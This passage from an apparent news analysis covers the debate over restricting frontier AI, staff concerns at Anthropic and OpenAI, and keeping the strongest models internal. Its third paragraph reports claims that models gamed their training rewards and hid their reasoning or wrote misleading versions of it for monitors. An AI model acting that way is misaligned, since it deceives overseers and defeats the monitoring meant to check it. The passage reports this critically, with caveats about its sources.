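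Restrictions face strong opposition. CBS News reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed warnings about extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Others worry that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing unilaterally, and an agreement that excluded China would not address this concern.

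The companies' staff seem increasingly worried. On 24 November, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

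The sources said that models had become better at gaming their rewards in training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. If this is accurate, it undermines the kind of monitoring OpenAI expanded after July. The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, so the account is poor evidence of how many employees hold these views. It is better evidence that both companies are seriously discussing whether to stop releasing their strongest models.

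OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Most of the year's known pauses came later in development, affecting reinforcement learning or testing after the developer had built the underlying model.

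Some insiders favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through specialised products, for example in science or mathematics. The public would then learn less about these models, because developers usually publish system cards when they release a model. Anthropic's Risk Reports would still cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, but the summaries of internal risks that California requires go to state officials and are exempt from public records requests.
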